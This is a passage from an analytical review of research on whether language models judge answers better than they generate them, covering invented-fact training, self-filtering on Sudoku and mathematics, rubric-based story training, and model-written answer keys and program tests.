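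Another approach is to have a model choose among its own answers and compare its choices with random ones. Both selections draw on the same answers, so they have the same best and worst possible results. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap this way, as the rise in average quality when a model keeps only the answers it approves of. Despite the name, a positive gap shows only that the verdicts are better than chance, not that the model verifies better than it generates. Suppose the model in the first example judges 100 of its own answers, 40 of them right, and gives the correct verdict on 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It accepts 24 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, a gap of 10 points. The gap is positive even though the model is worse at judging answers than at producing them once lucky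 guesses are discounted.

Davidson and colleagues also distinguish three gaps: a factual gap between recalling a fact and recognizing it, a computational gap between finding a solution and checking one, and an aesthetic gap between producing good work and recognizing it. The factual gap is the easiest to study because facts have right answers and researchers can control which training sentences contain them.

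### Learning, forgetting and updating invented facts

Only the companies that train commercial models know how often a given fact appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts about subjects such as medicine and politics, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models were a smaller and a larger version of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained no questions. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They worded the second question both ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well by always agreeing.

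In the first phase, acquisition, all eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, some verified well above chance while generating almost nothing correctly. The gap mostly closed with more training, and sooner in the larger models, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4. The training loss, which developers usually watch to track learning, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

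In the second phase, the models trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. They soon could no longer produce the invented answers. Their accuracy at verification fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

The third phase replaced the answer in every paraphrase with a new one. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often leaves that out too. An LLM judge of factual accuracy could therefore approve an outdated answer that it would no longer generate.

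The verification test was fairly easy. According to the paper's appendix, the false statements paired an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria, so a model could pass by accepting any pair of invented names it had seen. The researchers avoided false pairs of invented names because nothing in the data ruled them out, but nothing in the data ruled out the old answers in the third phase either. Accepting both the old and new answers may be reasonable for some facts, since a disease can have two cures.

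### Recall and recognition in leading models

To check the result on commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used facts with different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The wrong candidates were within 2% of the true value for the index and within 10 points for the scores. The models generally could neither recall nor verify the most obscure facts, could verify some facts they could not recall, and could do both for the best-covered ones.

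For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, so its corrected judging accuracy was 68%. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT-5.4 will accept only the right score 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, assuming its two verdicts are independent.

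Across all the dates and all three kinds of fact, the advantage disappears. The paper reports the gap without correcting for guessing. The last column below adds that correction.

| Model | Solving accuracy | Balanced judging accuracy | Reported gap | Corrected judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 points | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 points | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 points | −22% |
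| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 points | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 points | 34% |

For every model except GPT-5.4 nano, solving accuracy and corrected judging accuracy are within 4 points of each other, as expected if each model could verify the facts it could recall and guessed at the rest. The small differences also weaken the paper's finding that smaller models have larger gaps. Nano has the largest reported gap, but its verdicts are less accurate than random guessing. However, GPT-5.4 did judge the 2013 games more accurately than it recalled them, so for its averages to be this close, it must have done worse at judging than at recalling elsewhere.

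More reasoning did not help much. With greater reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of correct statements, up from 71%, but rejected 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%.

These models also had the problem with outdated answers. Only one song holds a given place in the American singles chart each week, so accepting two answers here is an error. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same place the week before or after.

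Song and colleagues found almost no gap between evaluating and generating answers to trivia questions. When Qwen-2 models filtered their own answers to 3,610 questions, accuracy rose by less than 1 point, although the largest model got only 41% right, leaving plenty of room to improve. They suggest that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap exists only while a fact is partly learned, and that the models may have been past that stage. That explanation would require nearly every fact to be either well learned or not learned at all. Another likely reason is that the wrong candidates were the model's own mistakes, which are probably the wrong answers it is most likely to accept.

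### Arithmetic, Sudoku and mathematics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of three abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*: answering, telling whether an answer is flawed, and stating the flaw. They used each of the last two to choose the better of two answers, and compared the chosen answer with the average answer. The tasks included summarizing one aspect of a text, adding six-digit numbers, logic puzzles and reading comprehension.

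The models' verdicts improved the choice except on tasks that a model could not do at all. Choosing by written critiques worked better than choosing by verdicts for addition and reading comprehension, but worse for summaries and logic puzzles. For summaries, this difference did not shrink in larger models. A model may thus be able to detect that a summary is poor without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may instead recognize the style of people who tend to write flawed summaries. Its verdicts would then be useful on that dataset, but they would partly measure who wrote the summary.

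Song and colleagues studied mathematics and Sudoku two years later, with up to 128 answers per problem. In mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their answers. With the most reliable judging prompt, the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieved rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. The researchers also trained models repeatedly on their own filtered answers. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size, and the answers became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected unusual but correct answers.

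The Sudoku puzzles had only four rows and four columns, so checking a grid takes 48 look-ups, but Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own grids. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and using its own checks to filter its grids raised this to 25.8%. This large gain fits the theory that checking such puzzles is easier than solving them, but a model has to be capable enough to do the checking.

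*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar division between subjects. It measured how much accuracy improves when a model keeps generating answers until a judge accepts one, and the gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Tasks that were easy to solve also tended to be easy to verify, so a large gain does not necessarily mean that a judge can help with the hardest problems. The paper recommends using judges that "think differently" from the model whose answers they check.

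*Hard2Verify* (2025) looked at solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems. Three models judged each step of their own solutions, which people had also marked. The share of steps that a model judged accurately was consistently higher than the share it had got right. The paper takes this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge can match or beat the model's generating accuracy without being able to tell right steps from wrong ones. A judge that accepts every step has a judging accuracy equal to the model's generating accuracy, so any skill at spotting errors puts judging ahead. If only 30% of the steps are right, a judge that rejects every step is 70% accurate. The result shows that the models judged better than they would have by accepting everything, but comparing the two abilities would require balanced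 accuracy.

### Judging stories with a changing rubric

Stories have no answer key, so training a model to write better ones depends on judging their quality. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use the model itself as the judge. Qwen3-4B writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one rubric criterion, such as plot coherence. A story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Training adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half.

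The method assumes that the model is better at recognizing a good story than at writing one. In a test of this assumption, models compared every pair from a set of their own stories and picked the best. The chosen stories beat ordinary ones more than half the time, and their advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. It was also greater for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. But GPT-5.2 decided which stories were better, so a taste it shared with the models would look like skill at judging. Like Song and colleagues' measure, the test also shows only that the model chooses better than chance. That is enough for training, but it does not establish that the model judges stories better than it writes them.

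Human preferences are better evidence that training helped. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.53. The model's judgments therefore reflected something people value in stories.

Training went less well with a fixed rubric and a score for each story. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. When the model was trained on a single criterion for 200 steps, its performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. The criterion covered only part of what makes a story good, and the model began to get worse at the rest.

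Much of the improvement over the fixed rubric came from comparing stories in pairs. On one fiction benchmark, training with fixed scores gave a win rate of 57.5% against the original model, pairwise comparison raised it to 69.6%, and gradually adding criteria raised it to 73.9%. Pairwise comparison mattered much less on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, where scores improved by 14.6% with the full method and by 13.4% without pairwise comparison. Motwani and colleagues say this is because a judge can check many of the health criteria directly, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects.

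### The generative paradox and Self-[In]Correct

*The Generative AI Paradox* is the best-known argument that models may generate better than they understand. It claims that if a person and a model write equally well, the person will be better at choosing the right answer or answering questions about the text. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched or beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing the right one. This was true of both models on 7 datasets.

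A model can fit this pattern and still be better at judging than at generating. In the paper's tests with images, models chose the right picture more often than models produced one, but people chose the right picture more often than models did. The results therefore give reason not to assume that a model that writes fluently also judges well. They are weaker evidence about which of the two tasks is easier for a model.

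*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) directly compared how well models answer questions and how well they evaluate answers, using 905 trivia questions. Each judge answered the questions and then marked other models' answers without an answer key. In the table below, the fourth column gives roughly the score a judge would have received by accepting every answer, and the last column covers only the questions that the judge had answered correctly.

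| Judge | Solving accuracy | Judging accuracy | Accepting everything | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% | 32% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% | 16% |

PaLM-2 did no better than a judge that accepted everything, although going by the second and third columns it was the only model better at judging than at generating. It missed most wrong answers, even when it could generate the right one. GPT-4 caught far more of them but still missed a fifth.

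Oh and colleagues also found that the judges often accepted correct answers to questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. GPT-4 did so in 35 of 45 cases. The researchers call this unfaithful because the verdict does not match what the model seems to know. But the model could equally have recognized an answer it could not recall, which is what a factual gap means. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to the same questions.

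Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, avoided the problem of different chance levels by having models choose among their own answers. The experiments covered mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, and in 54 of 56 the models' choices were not significantly better than random. They conclude that models are not reliably better at discriminating between answers than at generating them.

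The 54 results do not prove that the models' choices were worthless, because a test can easily miss a small gain. Any gain must also be small if, for most questions, a model's answers are either all correct or all incorrect. Llama 3 70B gained slightly on all four tasks, though none of the gains was significant by itself. Llama 2 7B did much worse than chance on trivia, where its accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted a model's worst answer whenever the model failed to state a choice in the required format.

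Newer models often choose usefully among their own answers, as the Sudoku and story experiments show, but *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models are still poor at checking their own answers. Training them to solve problems did not fix this, much as S2J found for a single model, but training them to check their answers improved their solving about as much as ordinary training did, and with more efficient reasoning.

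### Judging answers and listing them all

A model that writes an answer key has to produce every acceptable answer, which is harder than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared listing every acceptable answer with judging single answers. Models received lists of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. The figures are F1 scores.

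| Model | Judging each word | Listing all that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The three smaller models could express the rules correctly in code, and the short programs they wrote to test each word scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Some of the difficulty came from the format, since the 3-billion-parameter model often listed words that were not in the original list. It helped to have the models mark every word as fitting or not, but this did not close the gap.

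Reasoning nearly closed the gap between judging and listing. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 at judging and 0.67 at listing; with reasoning, it scored 0.98 at both. Claude Opus 4.8's listing score rose from 0.88 to 0.96, compared with 1.00 at judging. The weakness therefore applies mainly to models that write a list without reasoning first, though companies may well produce answer keys that way to save money.

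Omissions are also harder to catch than wrong inclusions. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to think of the missing word, not just check the words on the list. When models reviewed lists with planted errors, they flagged lists with an extra word 30 percentage points more often than correct lists. For lists with a missing word, the difference was 9 points, and its interval included zero.

Tests for computer programs can reject correct work, just as an incomplete answer key can. Chen and colleagues had models write tests from a description of what a program should do, then ran the tests on programs known to be right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B's tests rejected 97% of the wrong programs but accepted only 42% of the right ones. Most faulty tests specified the wrong output, and others required behaviour that was not in the description. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 write better tests, but it did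 not help GPT-5.1.

The same study had models judge the programs directly, but the F1 scores make the judges look better than they are. About 63% of the programs were correct, so a judge that accepted every program would score 0.78. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.90, which shows skill, but the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions scored 0.76 and 0.74, which could mostly reflect leniency.

A correct program helps to find faulty tests. Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. The remaining sets wrongly rejected at most 5% of other correct programs, but for most models fewer than 4 in 10 sets were left. Replacing the wrong expected outputs with the correct program's outputs made many of the discarded sets usable. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of usable sets rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired tests still caught about 95% of wrong programs.
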